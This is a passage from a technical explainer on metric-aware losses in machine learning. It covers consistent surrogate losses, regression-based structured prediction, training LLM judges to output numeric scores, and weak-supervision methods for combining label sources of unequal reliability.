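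Rankings under the Kendall tau distance also fail the test. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are each 2 apart, so a ranking on a shortest path between every pair of them would be 1 away from each, for a total distance of 3. But the smallest total distance from any ranking to these three is 4, so no such ranking exists.

The theorem guarantees that the margin loss is consistent for all tree-shaped metrics. The simplest case is the absolute difference between numerical scores, since a line of scores is a tree without branches. With enough data, the margin loss therefore leads to the median score. The loss is also consistent with any metric for inputs where one output has a probability of at least one half. Margin losses are therefore reasonable where annotators mostly agree, but risky for open-ended tasks.

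Some variants of this loss are consistent for at least some tasks, but each has a drawback. One takes the maximum over a smaller set and is consistent for exact matching but not for squared differences. Another combines a maximum with a minimum and is consistent for every task loss, but it is harder to compute. Osokin and colleagues mention two related losses, the structured ramp and probit losses, that are consistent but not convex, so training is not guaranteed to find their minimum.

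*Structured Prediction Theory Based on Factor Graph Complexity* (2016) derives the margin loss and the likelihood-based loss of conditional random fields from one general formula. If u is the margin the task requires and v is the margin the model achieves, the margin loss uses max(0, u − v), while the conditional random field loss uses a smoothed version, log(1 + e^(u−v)).

### Least squares

A third approach represents each label as a vector and learns to predict the vector by ordinary regression. It applies to any task loss with an implicit loss embedding, which is a pair of functions ψ and φ that turn outputs and labels into vectors such that

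L(z, y) = ⟨ψ(z), φ(y)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds the results. Ciliberto, Rosasco and Rudi (2020) note in *A General Framework for Consistent Structured Prediction with Implicit Loss Embeddings* that every loss on a finite set has such an embedding. For these losses, φ(y) can be a vector with a 1 in the position for y and 0 elsewhere, and ψ(z) can list the loss of predicting z against each possible label. Many losses on continuous outputs also have such embeddings, including the absolute and Huber losses on a bounded range.

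The predictor follows in a few steps. Inner products are linear, so the expected loss of predicting z is ⟨ψ(z), g*(x)⟩, where g*(x) is the average of φ(y) given x. Squared loss elicits the mean, so least-squares regression can estimate g*. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on complicated functions, minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(yᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖g‖²

over the n training examples. Its solution is a weighted sum of the training labels' vectors:

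ĝ(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) φ(yᵢ), with weights α(x) = (K + nλI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is a table of the similarities between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and k(x) lists the similarity of each training input to x. Putting ĝ in place of g* gives

⟨ψ(z), ĝ(x)⟩ = Σ αᵢ(x) ⟨ψ(z), φ(yᵢ)⟩ = Σ αᵢ(x) L(z, yᵢ)

and so the predictor is

f̂(x) = the z with the smallest Σ αᵢ(x) L(z, yᵢ)

The formula no longer contains the vectors, so the program doesn't need to construct them. It compares the new input with the training inputs, uses that comparison to weight the training labels, and returns the output with the smallest weighted loss.

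If the task loss is a squared distance, this output is a weighted Fréchet mean of the training labels. Suppose the three nearest training inputs share the weight equally, and their labels are the rankings ABC, ABC and BCA. Under the squared Kendall tau distance, the prediction is BAC, the same as when three annotators gave those rankings for one input. Ridge regression can also produce negative weights, which push the prediction away from a label, so its predictor is a Fréchet mean only in a looser sense.

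Training time and memory depend on the number of examples, n, but not on the number of possible outputs. Ridge regression takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², so ten times as many examples take about a thousand times as long. Ciliberto and colleagues list two alternatives that take time proportional to n^2.5, with the same kind of guarantee. The search for the best z happens at prediction time and can be as hard as finding a Kemeny ranking.

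The method is consistent if the similarity measure is rich enough to approximate any continuous function. The proof uses an inequality that links the two losses. If the regression's expected squared error is within η of its minimum, the expected task loss is within 2c√η of the best possible, where c is a constant that depends on the loss. If g* also belongs to the family of functions that the regression can represent, then for large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

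expected loss of f̂ − expected loss of f* ≤ C log(4/δ) n^(−1/4)

where C depends on the loss, the similarity measure and how complicated g* is. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples. For smoother problems the rate approaches n^(−1/2), at which four times as many are enough. Vishwakarma and colleagues take the squared-distance version of the bound as their benchmark for training on pseudolabels.

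The constant can matter more than the rate. For a closely related least-squares surrogate, Osokin and colleagues calculate how close to its minimum the surrogate must get to guarantee a task loss within ε of the best. The answer is ε²/(4k) for exact matching over k possible outputs, and ε²/(8T) for the share of errors in T yes-or-no decisions, provided the scores are sums over the separate decisions. With 20 decisions, and so about a million possible outputs, an ε of 0.1 requires the surrogate to be within 0.0000000024 of its minimum for exact matching, but only within 0.00006 for the share of errors. Giving partial credit therefore makes learning easier as well as fairer, but without the restriction on the scores, the share of errors is nearly as hard as exact matching. Their analysis also implies that an inconsistent surrogate is sometimes better, because it can reach a modest accuracy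 exponentially faster.

A neural network can learn the weights instead of computing them from a fixed similarity measure. In *End-to-End Deep Learning for Predicting Metric Space-Valued Outputs*, Zhou, Iao and Müller (2025) train a network to output one positive weight per training label, take the weighted Fréchet mean, and adjust the network to reduce the squared distance to the true label. They compared their method with up to five other regression methods on simulated probability distributions, networks and matrices, and theirs had the lowest error at every sample size. With 2,000 examples, its error was 0.218 on distributions and 1.73 on networks, against 0.295 and 3.02 for the next best method. A large enough network could fit the training data perfectly by putting all the weight on each example's own label, so it is important to use held-out data to decide when to stop training.

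### Predicting labels that never appeared in training

Fréchet means can also help classifiers that are already trained. *Geometry-Aware Adaptation for Pretrained Models* (Roberts, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Loki, a method that changes only the classifier's last step and needs no further training. An ordinary classifier outputs its most probable label. Loki outputs the Fréchet mean weighted by the classifier's probabilities, searching over all labels in the metric space, including any that were missing from the training data. To do this, it multiplies the list of probabilities by a fixed table of negative squared distances and picks the label with the highest score.

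Suppose a classifier scores essays from 1 to 5, but its training data contained only 1s and 5s. For a new essay, it gives 1 and 5 a probability of one half each.

| Prediction | Expected squared distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 |

If a classifier trained only on scores of 1 and 5 gives them equal probability, Loki predicts 3, a score the classifier has never seen. If the probability of a 1 rises to 75%, the prediction moves to 2. These intermediate predictions depend on squaring the distance. With the Fréchet median, which uses unsquared distances, all five scores would tie at equal probabilities, and the prediction would otherwise always be 1 or 5.

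The example also shows that the method assumes the reason for an even split in probability doesn't matter. A classifier might split its probability evenly because the essay is average, or because it is brilliant by one standard and terrible by another, and Loki predicts 3 in both cases.

The number of labels the training data must include depends on the metric. On a tree, Loki can predict every label after training on only the leaves. On a rectangular grid, two opposite corners are enough in principle, but many labels then tie. With those two corners on a 3 × 3 grid, a fixed tie-breaking rule can return at most five of the nine labels, whereas training on all four corners allows each label to be predicted without a tie. If all labels are equally far apart, Loki reduces to the ordinary rule and can't predict labels missing from the training data.

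Roberts and colleagues measured error as the mean squared distance between the predicted and true labels. They first tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on 100 image classes, all of which the ordinary rule could predict. With distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, Loki reduced the error from 24.3 to 19.6. Distances from the dataset's own coarser hierarchy reduced it by only 2%. Distances from CLIP's text embeddings reduced it by 11% for a smaller version of CLIP and 2% for a larger one.

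The gains could be much larger when most classes were missing from training. On a web-page dataset with 325,056 classes, which the researchers merged into 10,000 groups, Loki cut the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 76% to 81%. On a set of 9,419 medical topics, the reduction ranged from 3% to 15%. These comparisons measure error by squared distance, which favours Loki because Loki is designed to minimise it and because it rewards cautious predictions near the centre of the label space. A lower squared distance doesn't mean that more predictions are exactly right, though adjusting the confidence of CLIP's probabilities did improve accuracy in one test.

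The error bound for Loki assumes that each class's features follow a bell curve of the same known shape. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and another part remains however much data there is. More examples of 1s and 5s can make the probabilities accurate, but a model can't learn from them what a 3 looks like.

### Distance as a reward for language models

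A 100-token response from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible values. Next-token cross-entropy is a version of the likelihood approach that avoids summing over all of them. The next-token probabilities at each step add up to 1, so the probabilities of all complete responses do too.

But cross-entropy ignores the metric, so a model that puts 60% on the correct score of 4 has the same loss whether the other 40% is on 3 or on 1. The expected distance from the label does differ, at 0.4 and 1.2. Developers can train on this expected distance directly. For a policy π with parameters θ, it is

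J(θ) = E[ Σ π(z | x) d(z, y) ]

where the sum covers all responses z and E averages over prompts x and their labels y. If the reward for a response is r(z, y) = −d(z, y), then J(θ) is exactly the negative of the policy's expected reward. Minimising expected distance is therefore the same problem as maximising expected reward, the aim of reinforcement learning.

The gradient shows how to do this without listing the responses. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

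∇J(θ) = E[ Σ π(z | x) d(z, y) ∇log π(z | x) ]

The sum is now an average over the policy's own responses, so a developer can estimate it from samples. The metric need not be differentiable, so it can be any program that compares two outputs. Subtracting a constant b from the distance leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients add up to 0. If b is the typical distance, training makes closer-than-usual responses more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the label is 4, the policy samples 4, 3 and 1, and b is 1.3. Training then raises the probabilities of 4 and 3 and lowers that of 1. With exact matching and b set to 0.7, training would raise only the probability of 4 and would penalize 3 as much as 1.

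Graded distances matter most when exact matches are rare. A policy that ranks ten documents at random produces the correct order about once in 3.6 million attempts, so an exact-match reward would almost always be the same for every sample. A reward based on the Kendall tau distance usually differs between two random rankings, so training can begin by favoring the better one.

Cross-entropy training and training with a distance-based reward lead to different policies when labels vary. For one prompt, let D(z) be the expected distance from a response z to a label. The policy's expected distance is a weighted average of the D(z) values, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the response with the smallest D(z). That response is the Fréchet median, or the Fréchet mean if the reward uses squared distance. For essay scores of 2, 2, 3, 8 and 10, cross-entropy teaches a model to answer 2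 with probability 40% and 3, 8 and 10 with probability 20% each. A reward of negative squared distance teaches it to answer 5 every time. With trip plans, a distance-based reward could teach a model to propose the plan with all three luxuries, even though the friends cannot afford it.

### What the guarantees mean for large neural networks

Consistency concerns the minimum of the expected loss, when the model is flexible enough to reach it. Large networks are very flexible, but their losses are not convex in their parameters, and the theory doesn't guarantee that training reaches the minimum. The n^(−1/4) bound is for regression methods with a fixed similarity measure, independent training examples and a suitable amount of regularisation. It doesn't apply to a transformer that learns its own features by gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues analyse a neural network, but they prove only that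 good weights exist and that training approaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, up to an error that depends on the batch size. They assume a smooth loss and a bounded space of non-positive curvature.

The inequality that links regression error to task loss still applies to neural networks, because it holds for any function g. If a network's regression error is close to the minimum and the search over outputs is exact, the predictions from its vectors are close to the best possible. But nobody knows the minimum for a real dataset, because it depends on how much the labels vary.

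A similar bound holds for language models, but it is useful only when the model's cross-entropy is very close to the minimum. Suppose the cross-entropy on whole responses is κ above the minimum, and a program returns the response with the smallest expected loss under the model. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected task loss is at most M√(2κ) above the best possible, where M is the largest possible loss. For κ = 0.02, that is a fifth of M. In a response of 1,000 tokens, κ reaches 0.02 when the excess is 0.00002 per token. At 0.002 per token, the bound is twice the largest possible loss and is therefore uninformative.

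Training on expected distance removes the gap between surrogate and task loss, since the best policy under J is the best predictor. The objective is still not convex in the network's parameters, and training depends on which outputs the policy samples. If a policy almost never writes a working program, and its failed attempts are all about equally far from the reference, the samples give it little to learn from, even though the best policy would solve the task.

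## Training models to give numerical scores

Developers use scores from judge models to evaluate and train models. Judges usually write the score as text, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy, treating the score like any other token. A one-digit score has only ten possible values, so a program can calculate its expected loss exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

Cross-entropy ignores how far a wrong score is from the correct one. If an essay's correct score is 2 and a judge gives it a probability of 40%, the loss is about 0.92 whether the other 60% is on 1 or on 9. Training also pushes down no harder on the 9 than it would on the 1, because the gradient with respect to a wrong token's logit (its value before the model converts logits into probabilities) equals the token's probability.

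Suppose the judge puts 40% on 2, 30% on 7 and 30% on 8. The most probable score is 2, the median is 7 and the mean is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.3. A program that reads out the most probable token reports 2, even though 60% of the probability is on high scores.

### Reading out the expected value

The cheapest remedy changes only how a program reads the model's answer. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, propose a method called RAIL, which returns the number with the smallest expected loss under the model's probabilities. For squared loss, this is the mean:

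ŷ(x) = Σ k · p(k | x)

Here p(k | x) is the probability of score k for input x. In the example, RAIL returns 5.3 for squared loss and 7 for absolute loss. RAIL assumes the probabilities are accurate, which is reasonable after cross-entropy training on enough data.

Using the mean or median of a model's answers instead of its most likely answer reduces error modestly. Lukasik and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 on sentence pairs that people had scored from 0 to 5 for similarity. A weighted average of 16 sampled answers cut the root-mean-square error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. When the models predicted star ratings for Amazon reviews, taking the median cut the absolute error by 4% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest. Larger models sometimes put more of their probability on one answer, which brings the mean and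 median closer to it.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the mean and the mode of the score distributions from LLM judges without any special training. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

### Training on the expected value

If a program will read out the mean, developers can train the model to get the mean right. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, introduced this method, known as RAFT. Its loss is

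(ŷ(x) − y)²

where y is the label. If the label is 2, the example judge's loss is (5.3 − 2)² = 10.89. The gradient now depends on distance. It pushes the 8 down about 1.6 times as hard as the 7, though both have a probability of 30%.

*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) separates the effect of the readout from that of the loss. Su and Lease tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on six datasets of ratings for sentence similarity, translations and code. They measured the Pearson correlation between predicted and true scores, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. After fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the average correlation was 0.572 with the usual readout and 0.618 with RAIL. RAFT reached 0.661, so the loss contributed about as much as the readout.

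Number token loss, which Zausinger and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a penalty to cross-entropy wherever the correct token is a number. It has two forms. The squared-error form is (ŷ − y)², which for a one-digit score is the same as RAFT's loss, except that it considers only the probabilities of number tokens. The Wasserstein form is

Σ p(k | x) · |k − y|

*Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) describes this as the expected absolute deviation from the label. It is also the total distance the model's probability would have to move to be entirely on the label. The table compares four judges that all assign 40% probability to the correct score, 2.

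| Where the other 60% is | Cross-entropy | Squared error of the mean | Wasserstein form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 1 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| All on 9 | 0.92 | 17.64 | 4.2 |
| Half on 7, half on 8 | 0.92 | 10.89 | 3.3 |
| Half on 1, half on 3 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row shows a weakness of the squared-error form, where the loss is zero because the mean equals the label, even though most of the probability is on wrong scores. The Wasserstein form is zero only when all the probability is on the label.

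*HouseholdBench* (2026) tests predictions of how households respond to economic policies. In its experiments, adding a number token loss penalty to cross-entropy during fine-tuning improved predictions of numbers and probabilities and increased computation by only about 1%.

### Soft targets

Another approach keeps cross-entropy's aim of matching a distribution but changes the distribution. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, present DIST2Loss, which replaces the single correct token with a target that gives nearby tokens some probability:

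q(k) ∝ exp(−d(k, y) / τ)

Here d is the distance and τ controls how widely the target spreads. With squared distance and τ = 1, a label of 2 becomes a target with about 56% of the probability on 2, 21% on each of 1 and 3, and 1% on each of 0 and 4. Training minimises cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from this target. Because that weight is small, the softening is slight, and the combined loss is lowest when the model puts about 96% on 2 and 2% on each of 1 and 3.

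The target q is also the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward for token k is −d(k, y), plus a bonus of τ times the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). DIST2Loss therefore trains the model towards q directly, without sampling. This works only when each token has its own known reward.

Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to score responses, using 21,000 rated examples. On RewardBench, which checks whether the better of two responses gets the higher score, accuracy rose from 75.3% with cross-entropy to 85.3% with their method. On MT-Bench, it rose only from 87.3% to 88.1%. They had the resources for only one or a few runs of each experiment, so some of the ten-point gain may be due to chance.

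It is also unclear how much of DIST2Loss's benefit comes from using the distance between numbers. In a test repeated with ten random seeds, a small Llama model learned to fit straight lines, and DIST2Loss reduced its average error from 0.113 to 0.092. Replacing the distance-based target with ordinary label smoothing, which spreads a little probability without regard to distance, gave an error of 0.099, so two-thirds of the improvement remained without any information about which numbers were close.

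### Adding written reasoning

Judges often write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before giving a score. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combine this with RAFT. If s is the reasoning, their loss is

λ(Σ k · p(k | x, s) − y)² − log p(s, y | x)

The first term trains the expected score, and the second is ordinary cross-entropy on the reasoning and the score. The weight λ is usually 1.

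Training has two stages. The model first learns from reasoning written by GPT-4. It then writes its own reasoning for every training example, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on that reasoning, paired with the original scores. The second stage matters because the model has to rely on its own reasoning when developers use it as a judge. After the first stage, the model's typical error on its training examples was 0.12 with GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the reasoning used for training or the final model's own.

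TRACT still treats all the reasoning it trains on as equally good. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning to favour reasoning that leads to better scores. The model samples several chains of reasoning c for each input, and each receives the reward

r = −(ŷ(x, c) − y)² + λ log p(y | x, c)

The reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so its gradient has two parts:

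E[ r ∇log p(c | x) + ∇r ]

The first part makes reasoning with a high reward more likely. The second adjusts the score probabilities directly, as in supervised training.

A simpler method would use the negative squared error of the score the model writes as the reward. Suppose the label is 2 and one chain of reasoning leads to the example's probabilities, while another leads to 90% on 2 and 10% on 3. The most probable score is 2 in both cases, so the simpler reward is zero for both. With λ = 0, REAL's reward is −10.89 for the first chain and −0.01 for the second, whose mean score is 2.1.

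Both groups trained Mistral-7B on about 100,000 examples and measured its average correlation on four benchmarks. The two methods that used only cross-entropy for training took either the most probable score or a sampled score, and the others took the mean.

| Training method | Chiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no reasoning | 0.488 | – |
| Cross-entropy, GPT-4's reasoning | 0.557 | – |
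| RAFT, no reasoning | 0.623 | – |
| RAFT, GPT-4's reasoning | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| TRACT | 0.650 | 0.632 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | – | 0.641 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | – | 0.634 |
| REAL | – | 0.679 |

Reasoning improved RAFT by just 0.027, and only after the second stage. Using GPT-4's reasoning alone made RAFT worse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, untrained judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the mean. One likely explanation is that after writing reasons for a low score, a model puts nearly all its probability on low scores, so taking the mean adds little.

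REAL's gains are larger, but its comparison with RAFT is unfair to RAFT. The version that Zhang and colleagues call RAFT has the same score on each benchmark as the version Chiang and colleagues trained on GPT-4's reasoning, which is much weaker than RAFT without reasoning. With the larger Qwen3-32B, REAL scored 0.710 and RAFT scored 0.626, but Zhang and colleagues did not train TRACT at that size. The comparison with TRACT on Qwen3-8B is more informative. REAL scored 0.670 and TRACT scored 0.631. REAL did slightly worse than TRACT on the benchmark most similar to the training data, and its advantage came from the other three.

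GPT-4 generated the training scores and some of the benchmark scores. A higher correlation therefore partly reflects closer agreement with GPT-4, and not necessarily with people.

### Numbers with several digits

Losses that treat each digit separately can be misleading for longer numbers. If the label is 200, the digits of 199 differ from it by 1, 9 and 9, and those of 300 by 1, 0 and 0. Adding up these differences makes 300 look much closer than 199. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, instead let the model write the whole number and use the number's negative squared error as the reward.

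They first trained small networks with cross-entropy on 100 datasets of tabular data, writing each number as eight binary digits. Further training with their best reinforcement learning method reduced the average error from 0.533 to 0.515. Number token loss reduced it to 0.531 at best, and DIST2Loss increased it to 0.581 when the program averaged the sampled answers. Binary digits put both token-level losses at a disadvantage because a wrong digit is always 1 away, so neither loss can give partial credit for a near miss. But the same reinforcement learning method also explained the most variance with every other base they tried, up to 10.

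They also fine-tuned a language model that predicts how much memory programs use or how long they take to run. Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation from 0.935 to 0.967 for memory and from 0.536 to 0.598 for running time. Both token-level losses lowered the rank correlation for memory. Even the best model explained less than 9% of the variance, so it was much better at ordering programs than at predicting their values.

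Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, do not use distance. Their digit entropy loss penalises probability on wrong digits regardless of how far they are from the correct one, because digits in dates, addresses and serial numbers are not quantities. Across five models and seven mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy over cross-entropy by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 2.2 for number token loss and 0.3 to 2.4 for DIST2Loss. In a test on one model, adding a distance term to digit entropy loss lowered accuracy from 55.1% to 54.3%. However, mathematics benchmarks give no credit for near misses, so these results are weak evidence against using distance for ratings.

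### Separate regression heads

Instead of writing a score as text, a model can produce it through a regression head, a small network that turns the model's internal representations into a number. Because the output is a number, developers can train the head with an ordinary numerical loss. The head in RELISH starts with a learned vector, updates it three times using the representations of all the input tokens, and then converts it into a score. The language model stays unchanged, and the head has fewer than four million parameters.

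In Su and Lease's comparison, RELISH had an average correlation of 0.729, against 0.661 for RAFT. A simple linear head reached only 0.444, so the design of the head matters a great deal. RAFT did better than RELISH with fewer than 256 training examples. Su and Lease did not test RELISH against TRACT or REAL, and RELISH writes no reasoning that a person could check.

RELISH also predicts only one number. In *Decoding-Based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) found that models trained with cross-entropy to write numbers as tokens matched standard heads that output a single number on ordinary regression tasks, and could also represent whole distributions.

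### When raters are split

So far the label has been a single score. Suppose instead that 40% of raters give an essay a 2, 30% give it a 7 and 30% give it an 8. The mean is still 5.3, but no rater gave the essay a middling score. An essay that 70% of raters score 5 and 30% score 6 has the same mean.

RAFT's loss can't distinguish these two essays. When labels vary, the expected loss is the variance of the labels plus the squared error of the predicted mean. The variance doesn't depend on the model, so any distribution with a mean of 5.3 is optimal. A model could learn to put 70% probability on 5 and 30% on 6 for the divisive essay without increasing its loss.

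Adding a cross-entropy term solves this problem in principle. The true distribution minimises cross-entropy and has the right mean, so it minimises both terms. TRACT and REAL both include a cross-entropy term for the score. In REAL's experiments, removing this term only lowered the correlation from 0.679 to 0.660, but correlation doesn't measure whether a model predicts a split correctly.

When raters disagree, the Wasserstein form of number token loss conflicts with cross-entropy. On its own, it is lowest when all the probability is on the median, which is 7 for the divisive essay. When it is added to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3, the distribution that minimises the combined loss has 34.5% on 2, 34.9% on 7 and 30.6% on 8, making 7 the most probable score. DIST2Loss largely preserves the split, because at its usual weight it moves only about 4% of each label's probability to other scores.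 Reinforcement learning that rewards only the negative squared error of the written score favours answering 5 every time. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning cut the entropy of the model's outputs by more than half.

A developer who wants to preserve disagreement can train on individual ratings with cross-entropy and keep all the predicted probabilities. The probabilities would show that 40% of raters are likely to give the essay a 2 and 60% at least a 7. The developer can still calculate the mean, median or mode from them later. If a dataset records only the average rating, no choice of loss can recover how the raters were split.

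When a judge writes its reasoning first, the score probabilities after one chain of reasoning may not show the full range of opinion. The judge might call the essay original in one chain and incoherent in another, and reach a confident score each time. Sampling several chains and averaging their score probabilities would give a better estimate of the distribution. Averaging ten of REAL's answers instead of using one raised its correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681, but correlation measures the accuracy of the mean, not of the spread.

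A wide distribution can also mean that raters would agree on a score, but the model is unsure which one. Developers can check by collecting several ratings for each of many essays to which the model assigns the example's probabilities. If the raters of each essay split roughly 40:30:30, the model has predicted real disagreement. If they agree on each essay, but give 40% of the essays a 2 and the rest a 7 or an 8, the spread reflects the model's uncertainty.

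## Combining sources of unequal reliability

Suppose a developer needs scores for a million essays and has three cheap sources: crowd workers, a short program that checks for common faults, and a small language model. One source is probably much better than the others, but the developer can't tell which without any correct scores. A plain average weights all three equally. A label model estimates each source's reliability from how often the sources agree, so that the better ones can be given more weight. Researchers call this approach weak supervision.

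### How a label model describes mistakes

Shin and colleagues assume that a source's probability of giving a label falls exponentially with that label's distance from the truth:

p(λⱼ | y) ∝ exp(−θⱼ d(λⱼ, y))

Here y is the true label, which nobody observes, λⱼ is the label from source j, d is the metric, and θⱼ is the source's reliability. A source with θⱼ = 0 gives random labels.

Suppose the true ranking is ABC and d is the Kendall tau distance, the number of reversed pairs. With θ = 0.69, each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability. The source submits ABC 38% of the time, BAC and ACB 19% each, and the complete reversal, CBA, 5%. With θ = 2.3, each reversed pair divides the probability by ten, and the source submits ABC 82% of the time.

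This is the Mallows model of rankings, except that each source has its own θ. For numbers, with squared distance, the same formula gives errors that follow a bell curve, which is narrower for more reliable sources. For yes-or-no labels, it gives each source a fixed probability of being right.

The full model also has terms for pairs of sources that tend to make the same mistakes. Without those terms, the model treats the sources' errors as independent, so one source's mistake on an item doesn't change the probability that another source is also wrong.

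### Estimating reliability without true labels

Take yes-or-no labels, written as +1 and −1, and suppose that each is the true label half the time. Define a source's accuracy a as the average of λy, which is the share of its labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. Nobody can calculate this directly without knowing y. But anyone can calculate the average of λ₁λ₂, the share of items on which two sources agree minus the share on which they disagree. Since y² = 1,

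λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁y)(λ₂y)

If the sources err independently, and equally often on positive and negative items, the average of this product is the product of the averages, a₁a₂. Three sources therefore give three equations. Suppose the averages are

a₁a₂ = 0.54, a₁a₃ = 0.45, a₂a₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81, so a₁ = 0.9. Then a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.5. The sources are therefore right 95%, 80% and 75% of the time.

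This is called the triplet method, and it needs at least three sources because, with only two, accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 have the same product as 0.75 and 0.72. Even with three, accuracies of −0.9, −0.6 and −0.5 fit the data as well as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so the developer has to assume that the sources do better than chance on average. The estimates also become unstable if a source is close to guessing, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

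For numerical labels, measured from their mean, the formula becomes

a₁ = √(e₁₂ e₁₃ E[y²] / e₂₃)

where eⱼₖ is the average product of the labels from sources j and k. The developer needs some prior estimate of E[y²], the variance of the true labels.

Another version uses only distances. If numerical errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared distance between two sources is the sum of their expected squared errors. The first source's expected squared error is therefore

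½(D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃)

where Dⱼₖ is the average squared distance between sources j and k. Three essay judges with average squared differences of 5, 10 and 13 have expected squared errors of 1, 4 and 9. Shin and colleagues used this simpler version in their ranking experiments.

### Turning reliability into weights

The combined label is the output z with the smallest weighted total distance to the sources' labels:

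ŷ = the z with the smallest Σ θⱼ d(λⱼ, z)

If the sources err independently, this is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true label. With squared distances, it is a weighted Fréchet mean.

For yes-or-no labels, each source's weight θ is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right. The three sources above have weights of 2.94, 1.39 and 1.10. The first weight is larger than the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches the first source and is right 95% of the time, compared with 93% for a majority vote.

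For the three essay judges, the weights are proportional to 1, 1/4 and 1/9. If they score an essay 7, 4 and 2, the plain average is 4.3 and the weighted average is 6.0. Across many essays, the plain average has an expected squared error of 1.56, worse than using the best judge alone. The weighted average has an expected squared error of 0.73.

Weights can also change a combined ranking. Suppose two sources, each with weight 1, submit ABC, and a third source with weight w submits BCA. The Fréchet mean is ABC if w is below 2/3, BAC if w is between 2/3 and 6, and BCA if w is above 6. The Fréchet median changes directly from ABC to BCA when w passes 2.

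A single reliability estimate per source can be too crude when a source's accuracy depends on the true label. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (Meir, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimates a worker's accuracy from the worker's average similarity to everyone else, and describes a case where this fails. Two labels, A and B, are equally common. Half the workers always recognise A but guess when the truth is B, and the other half do the reverse. Every worker is right 75% of the time and has the same average similarity to the rest, so the estimates can't separate the two groups.

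One solution is to estimate a separate accuracy for each label a worker reports. For example, if a worker always recognises A but sometimes mistakes B for A, their B labels are always right, while their A labels might be right only two-thirds of the time. On one image dataset, using these estimates to decide when to stop collecting labels matched the baseline's accuracy with 81% as many labels.

### Metrics that don't fit in ordinary space

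The triplet formula multiplies labels, so the labels need coordinates. Rankings have a natural set, with one coordinate for each pair of items. The coordinate is +1 if the pair appears in alphabetical order and −1 if it does not, so ABC becomes (1, 1, 1) and BCA becomes (−1, −1, 1). The squared straight-line distance between two of these points is four times the Kendall tau distance between the rankings.

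For other labels, Shin and colleagues use multidimensional scaling, which searches for points whose straight-line distances match the metric. Some metrics can't be matched exactly. One example is a tree with a hub and three leaves, where each leaf is 1 from the hub and 2 from the other leaves. In ordinary space, the hub would have to be the midpoint of every pair of leaves, because it is 1 from each leaf and the leaves are 2 apart. No point can be the midpoint of all three pairs, so representing the tree in ordinary space distorts the distances and biases the estimated reliabilities.

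Vishwakarma and colleagues avoid the distortion with a pseudo-Euclidean space, where some coordinates count negatively:

squared distance = ‖u⁺ − v⁺‖² − ‖u⁻ − v⁻‖²

For the tree, the leaves are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the hub is at its centre. The squared distance from the hub to each leaf is then 4/3, but it should be 1. A third coordinate, whose squared difference is subtracted instead of added, corrects this. It is 0 for the hub and √(1/3) for every leaf, so the squared distance from hub to leaf becomes 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 and the distances between the leaves stay the same.

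A program finds these coordinates by choosing a base label, 0, and filling in a table of what the inner products would have to be:

Mᵢⱼ = ½(d₀ᵢ² + d₀ⱼ² − dᵢⱼ²)

The metric fits in ordinary space only if this table has no negative eigenvalues. For the tree, with the hub as the base, the eigenvalues are 2, 2 and −1. Positive eigenvalues give ordinary coordinates, and negative ones give coordinates whose squared differences are subtracted when computing squared distance. With both kinds, every finite metric space fits exactly. Even if the tree's branches are thousands of nodes long, it still needs only three coordinates, whereas giving each node its own coordinate would take thousands.

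### Estimating reliability with many possible true labels

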